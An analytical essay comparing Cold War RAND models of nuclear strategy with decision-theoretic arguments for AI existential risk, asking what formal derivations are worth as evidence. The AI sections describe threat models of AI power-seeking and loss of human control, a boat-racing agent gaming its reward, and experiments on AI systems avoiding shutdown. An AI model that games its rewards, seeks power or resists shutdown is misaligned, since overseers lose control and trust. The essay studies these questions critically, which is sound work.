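# Formal models as evidence in decision-theoretic arguments for AI risk

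## What the charge says, and what a formal model can show

A formal model is a simplified system, defined by mathematics or explicit rules, whose consequences a reader can derive exactly. During the Cold War, American analysts built such models to study a nuclear war between two armed superpowers, which nobody had fought. AI safety researchers now build them to study AI systems more capable than any that exist. Models appeal to both fields largely because they let people reason carefully from stated assumptions when they have no experience to draw on.

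Critics in both fields object that people tend to treat knowledge of a model as knowledge of the thing it represents. An analyst derives a result that is beyond dispute inside the model, and the clarity of the derivation makes readers confident about the world. But the result applies to the world only if the things in the model correspond to things outside it, and that correspondence gets far less scrutiny than the mathematics, so the charge can hold even when the algebra is correct. Philip Green and Anatol Rapoport made this charge against nuclear strategists in the 1960s, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said something similar about some arguments for AI risk.

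### RAND and the basic argument for AI risk

Many of the nuclear models came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force in its early years. *The Science of Strategy*, a book chapter on RAND's theory of deterrence, describes two signature methods. Systems analysis compared whole military systems by cost and effect under stated assumptions. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Amadae (2018) writes in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* that, with these tools, authority over nuclear strategy moved from experienced commanders to civilian theorists. In 1961 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, brought many of those civilians into the Pentagon.

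The journalist Fred Kaplan later complained that nuclear strategists did a great deal of quantitative analysis on very little data. In a history thesis, *Realistically imagining the unimaginable*, Li (2018) answers him with the case of William Kaufmann, a RAND strategist who served seven defense secretaries. Kaufmann never believed that the United States would fight a nuclear war, and in 1956 he warned that attitudes resting on prewar calculations "can change very rapidly once a conflict has begun". Li adds that Kaufmann later relied more heavily on such calculations. Still, his case shows that a person can work with these models for decades without mistaking them for the war, so critics have to prove the charge against particular inferences rather than a whole profession.

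The argument about AI has a standard outline. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets it out to look for weaknesses in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review a version of it for philosophers. It starts with capable agents that pursue goals. Companies have commercial reasons to build them, because such systems need less human direction, and training may produce goal-directed behaviour even where nobody planned it. The second step is that these agents may have the wrong goals. Developers have no reliable way to give a system exactly the aims they intend, and a system may behave well in training and turn out to pursue something else.

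The next step is the pursuit of power. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. Bales and colleagues imagine a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. It could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. The last step is loss of human control, which could happen because an AI system outthinks people, because cheap copying produces an enormous number of systems, or because people hand over authority voluntarily, as an army might hand over its drones.

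Proponents hold the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so they don't expect very intelligent systems to arrive at decent goals by themselves. Views on the conclusion vary widely. Bales and colleagues mention pessimists who take human extinction to be the default outcome, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 percent, and others who doubt that the risk is even that high. Formal results bear on only some of the steps in the argument. There are theorems about agents with goals and about the value of keeping options open, but none about whether armies will give AI systems control of their drones.

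### Expected utility, rewards and policies

The RAND analysts and the AI theorists drew on the same book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which contains both a theory of games and a theory of expected utility. A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

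Amadae explains the idea with a traveller who might go to London, Singapore or Cairo. Suppose her utilities are 100 for London, 30 for Singapore and 0 for Cairo. She can have Singapore for certain, or a lottery ticket with a 20 percent chance of London and an 80 percent chance of Cairo. The ticket is worth

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20,

which is less than 30, so if she maximizes expected utility she goes to Singapore. Raise the chance of London to 40 percent and the ticket is worth 40, and she should take it.

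The figure of 30 comes from what she would choose. If London is set at 100 and Cairo at 0, Singapore gets 30 when she is indifferent between Singapore and a ticket with a 30 percent chance of London. The number need not measure an amount of pleasure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function representing a person's choices in this way exists for anyone whose choices among lotteries meet certain consistency conditions. In AI safety, a utility maximizer is an agent that always does what maximizes some particular utility function, given its beliefs.

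Reward functions and policies are terms from reinforcement learning, in which developers run a system on a task, score the result and adjust the system to score better. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores, and a policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each state. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers wanted it to win races, but the reward function counted in-game points, and the system learned a policy of steering in circles, picking up points indefinitely.

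Saying that the system had a utility function with points at the top is a further claim. A reward function is part of how developers train a system, while a utility function describes how an agent chooses, and the two can differ. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues reported in 2022, a system learned to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, and learned to pick up shields because they helped. It kept picking up shields in places that had no monsters, where doing so wasted effort. Someone who knew only what the training was meant to reward would not have predicted this. In many formal models, by contrast, the agent has, by stipulation, the policy that earns the most reward.

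### Theorems, bridge principles and observations

If the traveller has utilities of 100, 30 and 0 and maximizes expected utility, then she prefers Singapore to the 20 percent ticket. This is a theorem, so it follows from its assumptions and no fact about an actual traveller could refute it. The claim that some actual person has those utilities and maximizes expected utility is a bridge principle, which links a term in the model to something in the world. What she does at the ticket counter is an observation. If she buys the lottery ticket, the theorem still holds, but a bridge principle is false. Her utilities may be different, or she may not maximize anything, and one purchase can't show which.

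The AI argument has the same parts. For many utility functions, a maximizing agent has reason to control resources that help it influence the outcome. The argument for danger also needs the bridge principle that AI systems will be maximizing agents, or close to it. Grace points out that exact maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house. It has a goal in some loose sense, but it would not look for strange new ways to tidy or try to acquire the street. She argues that if true maximizers are hard to use without causing damage, buyers may well prefer machines more like this one.

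A defender can say that a system need only be near enough to a maximizer, and Grace concedes that humans may already be near enough to be alarming. But how strongly a given system tends towards maximization, and how much of that tendency a disaster requires, are empirical questions on her account, and an abstract argument that some pressure exists doesn't settle either. Bales and colleagues do cite some evidence. Programmers built Auto-GPT, which gives ChatGPT internet access and other tools, as a deliberate attempt at a system with goals. That is a reason to expect more such systems, which supports the bridge principle a little but has no bearing on the mathematics.

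Another bridge principle concerns which goals count. Several formal results are about most goals, or about goals drawn at random. Bales and colleagues report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will shape real systems' goals, which may be quite untypical. The objection also applies to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's argument that some supposedly convergent means are not convergent, because he too assumes an agent whose desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires.

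### Prediction, illustration and proof of possibility

How much the bridge principles matter depends on what an author uses the model for. For example, in a game where two hostile countries both prefer peace to all-out war, but each does better by striking first whatever the other does, both countries strike.

Someone who offers the game as a prediction is claiming that two actual countries will go to war, or probably will. That claim needs every bridge principle: that governments choose as the players do, that the payoffs are right, and that no option is missing. A teacher might use the same game as an illustration, to show how countries that want peace could still end up at war, without taking a view on how likely that is. The game can also serve as a proof of possibility, showing that an outcome is coherent because it can follow from stated assumptions. If a colleague insists that countries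 which both prefer peace could never have reason to fight, one consistent example is enough to refute the claim.

Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments for AI catastrophe "as aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". This is sensible, but plausibility is still a claim about likelihood. It needs the same bridge principles as a confident prediction, only held less firmly. A proof that an outcome is possible cannot supply them, because a possible outcome may have a chance of one in ten or one in a billion.

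### Five questions to ask of each case

1. What did the authors prove or compute?
2. What bridge principles does the conclusion need?
3. What could have counted against it?
4. What happened when someone looked?
5. What use did the authors claim for it?

*The Science of Strategy* reports in its notes that one of Green's complaints about Herman Kahn, the RAND analyst who wrote *On Thermonuclear War*, was that his "calculations" were merely values he had assigned. Assigning a value doesn't prove or compute anything.

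In *Nuclear Rationality*, Snow (2025) contrasts RAND's advice about bombers with its analyses of nuclear war. People who flew bombers could tell the Air Force if the advice was bad. But nuclear war was hypothetical, so no pilot or general had the experience to refute an analysis of it. Snow is a fierce opponent of RAND, but the point does not depend on his politics.

Formal models of AI risk are somewhat easier to test than models of nuclear war. Researchers can put a present-day AI system in a situation where it might avoid shutdown and record what it does, but no one could stage a small nuclear exchange to check a model of a large one. The researchers then need one more bridge principle to connect that system's behavior to the behavior of more capable systems.

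The question about claimed use is included for fairness, because an author who offered only an illustration should not be blamed for a failed prediction. If her readers treated the illustration as a prediction, the charge applies to them.

### Who has made the comparison

The large literature comparing AI with nuclear weapons is mostly about policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She sorted them by whether they deal with the early development of a technology, international security, international institutions or domestic safety rules. None of her headings covers the use of models as evidence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts the risk thresholds that came out of Cold War nuclear analysis with the lack of agreed thresholds for AI. *Today’s AI Threat*, from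 CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

Matias (2026) comes closer in *Strange Stability*. He sees parallels between current debates about AI and the Cold War defence science described in the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name: central words that can mean whatever the speaker needs ("stability" then, "safety" or "alignment" now), experts with undisclosed financial interests, and officials who depend on speculative forecasts because they have no experience to go on. He criticises the interests and standing of experts and does not discuss theorems. Amadae starts from the Cold War and argues that its theory of rational choice left no distinction in principle between human beings and artificial intelligences, but her subject is nuclear strategy, not the case for AI risk.

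No published work seems to compare RAND's models with the arguments for AI risk and ask what the derivations in each are worth as evidence, though people have touched on the matter in online forums. The material for a comparison is split between two literatures, one by historians and critics of nuclear strategy and the other by AI researchers and philosophers such as Grace and Bales. The first is still growing. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, returns to Carol Cohn's 1987 study of how strategists' specialised language let them put off thinking about the deaths they were planning for. RAND has also started to publish game models of AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, derives the likely moves and payoffs in several versions of a race between countries to build AI with broadly human-level abilities.

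## Two RAND bomber studies, 1950 and 1954

Systems analysis grew out of the operational research of the Second World War. Armed forces had new inventions such as radar and long-range rockets but, as American Heritage recounts, only the vaguest ideas about how to use them, so scientists worked out the most efficient ways. Because the war was still in progress, the scientists could check their advice against the next month's operations. After the war, RAND's analysts took on a larger question with less evidence. They asked which bombers, bases and tactics the United States should pay for to fight a war several years away.

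RAND finished two well-known bomber studies, in 1950 and 1954. Each compared rival ways of reaching a set objective, down to the fuel and the spare parts. The Air Force rejected one study and accepted much of the other.

### Paxson's search for the best bomber

Edwin Paxson, a mathematician at RAND, led the strategic bombing study of 1950. He treated the design of a bomber force as a maximization problem, seeking the mix of aircraft, bombs and tactics that would do the most damage to Soviet targets, given a fixed budget and a limited supply of atomic bombs. His team compared a very large number of combinations and favoured turboprop aircraft, which are slower than jets but cheaper to fly over long distances. Large numbers of them could swamp the Soviet defences, and the losses would be affordable.

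The Air Force wanted jets and rejected the advice. Critics complained that the study counted dollars and bombs but put no value on the crews' lives.

Paxson's arithmetic may well have been right. A few years later, Albert Wohlstetter and three RAND colleagues found that the cost of a bomber big enough to reach its target without refuelling rises ever more steeply with distance, and rises faster for turbojets than for turboprops. An analyst who minimizes cost at long range will therefore tend to choose turboprops. The weak point was a bridge principle, the claim that damage per dollar was what the Air Force ought to want. Computing could not have established that claim, and comparing more combinations only identified more exactly which one did the most damage per dollar.

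RAND's analysts came to recognise the problem. The outline of *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a later RAND paper on method, lists maximizing a specific performance parameter as an example of too narrow a goal. It also warns against goals that are "broad but empty". National security is presumably one, since nobody can rank two bombers by it. That leaves intermediate criteria, which the paper calls useful but not final.

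The Air Force's refusal doesn't show that Paxson was wrong. Many of the officers who judged his work were pilots with a stake in fast aircraft, and no war tested his conclusions.

### The question about bases

The second study began with a seemingly routine request from the Air Force, which was building bases in Britain, Morocco, Alaska and elsewhere so that its medium-range bombers could reach the Soviet Union, and wanted RAND to look at the programme. In *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), Zarate and Sokolski's collection of Wohlstetter's writings, Henry Rowen, who worked on the study, recalls that the team soon noticed the request had left out the possibility of a Soviet attack on the bases. The bases were close enough for Soviet bombers to reach, and the Soviet Union had had the atomic bomb since 1949.

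RAND dates the start of the work to the summer of 1951 and its completion to 1953. The full account, known by its number as R-266, followed a year later. In it, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, took as their starting point the Air Force's earlier plan for 1956. The force would have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, counting the reconnaissance version. In peacetime most of them would sit on some 30 bases in the United States, and when war broke out they would move to a system of about 70 bases overseas. The team compared four broad ways of doing the job:

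1. Bombers move in wartime to advanced overseas bases, close to the Soviet Union, and operate from there.
2. Bombers move to intermediate overseas bases, farther back.
3. Bombers stay at bases in the United States, and tanker aircraft refuel them in the air.
4. Bombers stay at bases in the United States and land briefly overseas to refuel on the ground.

All four systems used the B-47, which was already in production. An error about its speed or its chances against Soviet fighters would affect all four, so much of it would cancel out when they were compared. Paxson, by contrast, had to estimate the cost and performance of many possible bombers, and an error about one of them could change which one came out best.

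Wohlstetter and colleagues traced the effects of a base's distance from the target, from a good point of entry into the Soviet defences, from its supplies in the United States, and from the places where the enemy could launch an attack on it. Moving a base closer to the target improves some of these distances and worsens others. They aimed to combine the effects into a single measure, the total cost of destroying a given set of targets.

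### What distance costs

A B-47 could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and still get home. This figure followed the military's standard rules, and the team warned that pilot technique, aircraft condition and formation flying would reduce it in practice. Targets lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the nearest American bases, along routes that avoided the worst of the defences.

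Tankers could close the gap, but they were expensive. A B-47 system cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles as at its unrefuelled radius, five times as much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200. The cost rose in steps because each step needed another tanker, and each additional tanker added less distance than the one before. A refuelling base on the ground was far cheaper. Building, equipping and supporting one added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of buying and running a wing of B-47s in the United States. Running the wing from a full operating base overseas added more than 50 percent to its peacetime cost.

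The team then combined these inputs in a simulated summer campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets. The campaign cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling. Most of the inputs were quantities that someone could look up or measure, such as the range of an aircraft in production or the price of a tanker.

### Bombers on the ground

None of this yet accounts for enemy strikes on the bases, where parked bombers are vulnerable. Wohlstetter and colleagues considered a 40-kiloton bomb, dropped accurately enough that half of all such bombs would land within 4,000 feet of the aiming point. They expected one bomb to destroy or seriously damage between 80 percent and almost all of the exposed aircraft, buildings, supplies and people on most bases.

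Losses among the bombers based at home depended on warning time. They estimated that a single mass attack in 1956, with 120 bombs aimed at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers, could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium-bomber force. With enough warning for the aircraft to take off, the loss would fall below 20 percent, leaving at least three times as many bombers. But 18 of the 30 or so home bases were near a coast or the Canadian border and would get less than two hours' warning, some of them less than one.

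Bases overseas were worse off. Five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, and most could expect so little warning that evacuation was not feasible. The team asked whether money could fix this, and found that it could to a degree. A package of radar, interceptors and blast protection raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 percent and cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 percent. The cost per survivor is the cost per bomber divided by the share that survives, so these figures imply that the package doubled that share:

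1.30 ÷ 0.65 = 2.

An analyst who looked only at the price of a bomber would have called the package a waste.

With ground refuelling, bombers would spend only two or three hours on a base near enemy territory, and there would be many more bases than the traffic required. Even at the busiest hour, only a small percentage of the force would be exposed. Feints and dummy aircraft would make it even harder for an attacker to guess which bases were worth bombing. The team estimated that the system would need only moderate changes to the bases the Air Force already planned.

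### Varying the assumptions

The weakest inputs were about the Soviet Union. "We have no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956," Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote. They dealt with this by sensitivity testing, which means varying an assumption across a plausible range and checking whether the ranking of the options stays the same.

If the Soviet Union attacks SAC with 30 bombs of 100 kilotons each and 200 Tu-4 bombers, advanced overseas bases do worse than ground refuelling but better than air refuelling. If the attack grows to 120 bombs and 400 bombers, they cost as much as air refuelling. Intermediate bases are the worst option overall, because they combine expensive flying with nearly the same vulnerability as advanced bases. Ground refuelling is the best option in both cases, and its cost barely changes.

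A proposal could fail these tests. Spreading bombers over more bases looked like a good defence against a small attack but helped very little against a larger one. The team expected Soviet stockpiles to grow quickly, so it advised against relying on dispersal. It preferred measures that got the bombers off the base before the bombs fell, because these worked about as well whether the enemy had many bombs or few.

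Another technique was to favour the rival option on purpose. RAND's paper on method calls this an *a fortiori* comparison and cites the base study when discussing it. If an option still loses after the analyst resolves a doubt in its favour, the exact size of the doubtful quantity no longer matters. For instance, the cost figures for air refuelling left out the bombers that would go astray while trying to meet several tankers, and air refuelling still lost.

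The team also used the technique to answer the Air Force's own doubts. A bomber based close to its targets can fly more missions in a given time. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) acknowledged that the Air Force gave such considerations great weight, though most of RAND's formal analyses had left them out. They asked whether it mattered that an overseas force might mount more than two and a half times as many strikes as the same force flying from home. In R-266 the team assumed that overseas bombers could fly twice as often. On a fixed budget, ground refuelling still destroyed targets faster, because so much of the overseas system's budget went on supplies, defences and bombers that never got off the ground. The test would have been stronger with the higher ratio from 1952. Even so, it included an objection from experienced people as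 a number that could have reversed the result.

These tests had limits, and the team stated several of them. Most of the simulated campaigns targeted Soviet industry. Overseas bases had an advantage against advancing armies and their supply lines, where plans change quickly, and would also look better if the Soviet atomic force turned out to be much smaller than expected. An analyst can also vary only the assumptions she has thought of. In the same year, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against ballistic missiles that arrived with essentially no warning. The ranking held across a wide range of bomber attacks, but it applied only to bombers and to a period of roughly five years.

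### Officers who could check the figures

RAND briefed the study widely to the Air Staff and at Air Force commands before the full report came out. In a 1968 letter to the historian Michael Howard, which Rowen quotes, Wohlstetter described years of detailed work on equipment reliability, radar warning, communications and supply, all of it open to officers who knew these things first-hand. He argued that an unsound study could not have survived scrutiny by men whose work and lives it affected. He added that the theory that SAC was vulnerable came out of the empirical work, and that the team had not started with it.

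He had a point but overstated it. A SAC officer could say whether a crew could refuel in three hours or whether a base had spare control surfaces in stock, but he had no special knowledge of how many bombs the Soviet Union would own in 1956. Officers also accept some unsound ideas. Szalai, in a dissertation on why RAND's early ideas took hold, argues that an idea "sounds right" to an audience when it fits the audience's traditions and its beliefs about its interests. If so, whether officers accepted a study or rejected it, as they did Paxson's, is weak evidence of whether it was correct. Their failure to refute claims they could have refuted is more useful evidence.

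The study's influence is less certain than its reputation suggests. Rowen, who co-wrote it, writes that the Air Force had accepted the main recommendation by the end of 1955 and had begun to limit overseas bases to refuelling. But R-266 itself records that Air Force plans had been moving away from the old system since early 1954, that some medium-bomber wings had already adopted refuelling bases, and that heavy bombers had always been due to operate in a broadly similar way. The growth of the Soviet stockpile was pushing planners in this direction whatever RAND advised. Because RAND had been giving briefings before the report appeared, the dates don't show whether the study caused the change or added to one already under way.

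A follow-up study is a clearer example of checking. In 1956 Wohlstetter's team studied what bombers should do when radar gives an ambiguous warning. One option was for them to take off and fly towards their targets until recalled. The team instead recommended a "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers turn back at a set point unless they receive an order to go on. The choice depends on whether radio messages get through, and in the autumn of 1957 SAC tested this by sending a recall message to ten airborne bombers. According to the report that Rowen quotes, none of them received it on high-frequency radio. One had a faulty set, one crew failed to monitor the right frequencies, and the other eight didn't hear it. SAC eventually reached all ten on another band, after they had struck their simulated targets. It adopted the fail-safe rule by the following spring.

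SAC could learn this without fighting a nuclear war because the team's argument included a testable claim about radios. The loss of 75 to 85 percent of the bombers remained an estimate that no one ever checked against an actual loss, although readers could inspect the parts that went into it.

### Soviet bombers and Soviet intentions

That estimate also depended on demanding assumptions about the attacker. Wohlstetter and colleagues expected the Tu-4 to be the mainstay of the Soviet long-range force in 1956, and a Tu-4 could not reach bases in the United States and return without refuelling. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to master refuelling or send its crews on one-way missions. It would also have had to carry out a well-coordinated mass strike against SAC.

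Rowen says that the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, the supposed Soviet lead in numbers of bombers, did not exist. He argues that this hardly affected Wohlstetter's case, which concerned the forces each side would have left after an attack, not the count in peacetime. He is partly right, because a country with fewer bombers could still do terrible damage to aircraft parked on a few dozen airfields. But the confidence expressed in R-266 depended on the size of the Soviet force, and R-266 said that a much smaller force would improve the case for overseas bases. Evidence of Soviet weakness is therefore relevant to how urgently the United States needed to move, even if ground refuelling would still have been the cheaper system.

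Wohlstetter came to describe military planning as a problem of "opposed systems", a phrase he used in the title of a 1968 essay. Rowen explains it as a contest in which each side can act to frustrate the other's plans. The base study already worked this way, letting the Soviet Union rearrange its fighters to meet each American system and aim its attacks at that system's characteristic weaknesses. The team had to assume that the Soviet Union would exploit an opening, which is a cautious assumption when deciding where to base aircraft, but it did not have to estimate how much Soviet leaders valued their cities or how likely they were to attack.

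RAND soon moved on to claims that did need something of the kind. According to Rowen, later research on SAC's vulnerability produced the idea that a government in an extreme crisis might judge it less risky to use nuclear weapons than to hold back. A SAC officer could not check from his own experience whether a Soviet leader would ever reason this way. The argument was new and contested, and it helped make the ability to strike back after an attack a central aim of American policy. Wohlstetter brought the danger to a wide public in his essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror".

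## RAND's game models of nuclear deterrence

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1959), Wohlstetter argued that two countries with nuclear weapons would not automatically deter each other, though many people at the time assumed they would. On his account, an attacker is deterred by the force the victim would have left after the attack. To retaliate, the surviving bombers must receive the order, have enough fuel to reach the enemy, get through the air defences and destroy their targets, and if any one of these steps fails, so does the retaliation.

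Officers could check most of these stages, as they had with the 1954 basing study, but they could not check whether a government that saw a chance to disarm its enemy would take it. Thomas Schelling, a Yale economist who had consulted at RAND in the summer of 1957, modeled that decision.

### A game of striking and waiting

In a simplified version of the game, two countries must each strike or wait without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each result to one country, and the values for the other country are the same with the roles reversed.

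| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 1 | 0 |
| **It strikes** | *a* | *b* |

The value *a* is less than 1, so each country prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack. The value *b* is greater than 0, because a country that launches its own attack suffers less than one attacked while its bombers are still on the ground.

Let *p* be the probability that the other side strikes. Waiting has an expected utility of 1 − *p*, and striking has an expected utility of (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. Striking is therefore better when

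(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* > 1 − *p*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *b*).

If *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50 percent. If *a* rises to 0.95, the threshold falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20 percent. Suppose a country puts the chance of an enemy attack at 30 percent. When *a* is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.70 and striking 0.62, so it waits. When *a* is 0.95, waiting is still worth 0.70 but striking is worth 0.725, so it attacks, although it would still rather have peace.

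The parameter *a* represents where a Soviet leader would rank a successful surprise attack on a scale from the disaster of being caught by one to continued peace. No intelligence service could tell 0.8 from 0.95 on that scale, yet the difference changes the advice. For any positive *b*, making a first strike more rewarding lowers the threshold, but the model doesn't show how close the two countries were to that threshold in 1958.

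### What Schelling found

The simplified game takes *p* as given. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) tried to explain where it comes from. He asked whether two rational players could end up in a war that neither wanted, purely because each feared the other's fear. He included the analysis in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, reissued as Schelling (1980). The analysis opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Even if each man starts with only a small temptation to shoot, that temptation seems bound to grow.

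In Schelling's model, each player gets 1 if both wait and 0 if both attack at once. A successful surprise attack gives the attacker *h* and the victim −*h*. Rescaled to match the table above, these payoffs are the special case in which *a* is twice *b*. Schelling also gave each player a fixed probability of attacking when he should not, through irrationality or by accident, and assumed that both players knew both probabilities. Waiting is stable as long as each probability is below 1 − *h*.

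When *h* is 0.5, the limit is 50 percent. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If the chance is 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Schelling found that the chance of an attack either stays at the level set by accidents or becomes a certainty. This contradicted the intuition that prompted his derivation, which was that each side's fear of the other's fear would push the chance up in steps, from 20 percent to 30 and then to 40.

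He then found a model in which each side's fear does increase the other's, using warning systems. A radar operator can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A country that grows more afraid will tolerate more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees the increased danger and adjusts its own system in the same way. Depending on the model's parameters, these adjustments either stabilize or keep growing. Even when they stabilize, both sides have more false alarms than they would if they chose together. If the two were equally likely to attack on purpose and had to have identical systems, they would do best with no warning systems.

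The historian Benjamin Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, argues that this second model owes little to game theory. Schelling trained in the 1940s as a Keynesian macroeconomist and learned to work out whether national income would settle after a shock. He applied much the same analysis to two frightened countries. On this reading, he took the idea of a stable balance from economics, and it applies to deterrence only if governments adjust to each other's current behaviour roughly as the equations require. Schelling offered no observations of governments doing so.

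### A hundred rounds for pennies

RAND had tested part of game theory on people some years earlier. In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two men play the same game 100 times, communicating only through their choices. The payoffs were in cents, with the row player's listed first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

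In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Yet both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The mathematician Albert Tucker later named this kind of game the prisoner's dilemma.

Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that Row earned 40 cents and Column earned 65 cents. Equilibrium play throughout would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents, while full cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. The actual earnings are possible only if both men cooperated in exactly 60 of the 100 rounds and Column cooperated ten more times than Row.

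Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners' Dilemma* names the players as the economist Armen Alchian and RAND's John Williams. In a second-hand story reprinted by Econlib (2013), Alchian's opponent was the first to try cooperating, Alchian was slow to respond, and their cooperation collapsed just before the end.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the usual theory. John Nash, who had devised the equilibrium, disagreed. He said the players had played one long game, in which each could react to the other's earlier moves, rather than 100 separate games.

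Constant defection is still the only equilibrium of the long game. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in round 100, so nobody has one in round 99, and so on back to the start. Nash did not expect players to reason through all 100 rounds, and thought they would instead come close to cooperating until the other defected and then defecting forever. Two players following that rule would be in equilibrium if they didn't know when the game would end. He proposed rotating the opponents and hiding all choices until the trials were over. Flood and Dresher printed his comment but kept their own interpretation.

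The experiment tested several assumptions at once: that the men cared about the pennies, that they saw each round as a separate game, and that they would play the equilibrium. At least one was false, but the result did not show which. The same uncertainty affects any use of the game to model nuclear strategy. The superpowers dealt with each other for decades, which resembles Nash's long game, but a successful surprise attack might have ended the game in one round.

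Later experiments did not settle how much people cooperate. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, another RAND paper, Lave (1960) compared studies with conflicting results and attributed the conflict mainly to differences between economists' and psychologists' techniques. If experimental technique can change how volunteers behave in a laboratory, such results are a poor guide to how a government would behave in a crisis.

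### The critics

Philip Green criticized the nuclear strategists in a magazine article, *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, before publishing his best-known attack on them, the book *Deadly Logic* (1966). In the article, he asked what use the method of science could be "when there are no data upon which it can operate". His main target was Herman Kahn, whose estimates of the deaths from a likely attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. Green could find no principle behind Kahn's choice of figures. Kahn also said he was confident that a country could handle radioactivity, physical destruction or mass casualties if each occurred alone. All three would occur together in a nuclear war, but Kahn admitted that his team had not studied how they would interact.

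Green had a different objection to Schelling, who had drawn on informal experiments. In one, two people had to divide $100 without communicating and received nothing unless their divisions matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might similarly settle on obvious limits, such as not using nuclear weapons in a small war. Green replied that Schelling had made no effort to provide "convincing linkages" between his experiments and international conflict. The volunteers shared a culture, played for trivial or imaginary stakes and had no history of hostility. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch created something like real hostility in similar experiments, he reached the opposite conclusions.

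This is a strong complaint about missing bridge principles, but Green goes too far when he suggests that analysts of this kind can prove anything they like. That is a fair description of someone who can choose a new casualty figure on every page. But once Schelling had fixed his payoffs and his rule of behaviour, he could not get the spiral of fear he had expected and had to report that, though he was free to choose his next model.

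Anatol Rapoport was a game theorist, so he did not object to the mathematics itself. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that the strategists had adopted a style of calculation that left out moral questions, and that they assigned probabilities to a nuclear war with no record of similar events to base them on. Schelling reviewed the book and, as Wilson recounts, reduced it to two claims: "strategic thinking is bad" and "game theory is to blame". He rejected the first and thought the second was mistaken about what strategists did. Schelling's summary is hostile, and even if game theory was not to blame, Rapoport's point about probabilities still applies to the 30 percent in the worked example.

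The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett directed operational research for the Royal Navy in the Second World War. He believed in applying numbers to war, and for that reason he objected to how he saw American analysts using them. In a 1961 essay, he contrasted their work with his wartime experience, when analysts could check their advice against real operations.

Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, political scientists who admired deterrence theory, wrote in 1989 that its power "is conceptual, not mathematical" and comes from a few simple principles that fit together. Amadae (2015) quotes them at the start of her chapter *Deterrence*, then argues that the principles led American policy astray. Mutual deterrence rests on a threat to destroy the other country after deterrence has already failed. Someone who judges every act by its consequences has no reason to carry out that threat, so an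 enemy may not believe it. She argues that strategists who accepted this view of rationality were drawn towards preparing to fight and win a nuclear war at every level, although neither superpower could escape destruction. She follows the change up to 1980, when President Carter signed a directive that prepared the United States for prolonged nuclear conflict.

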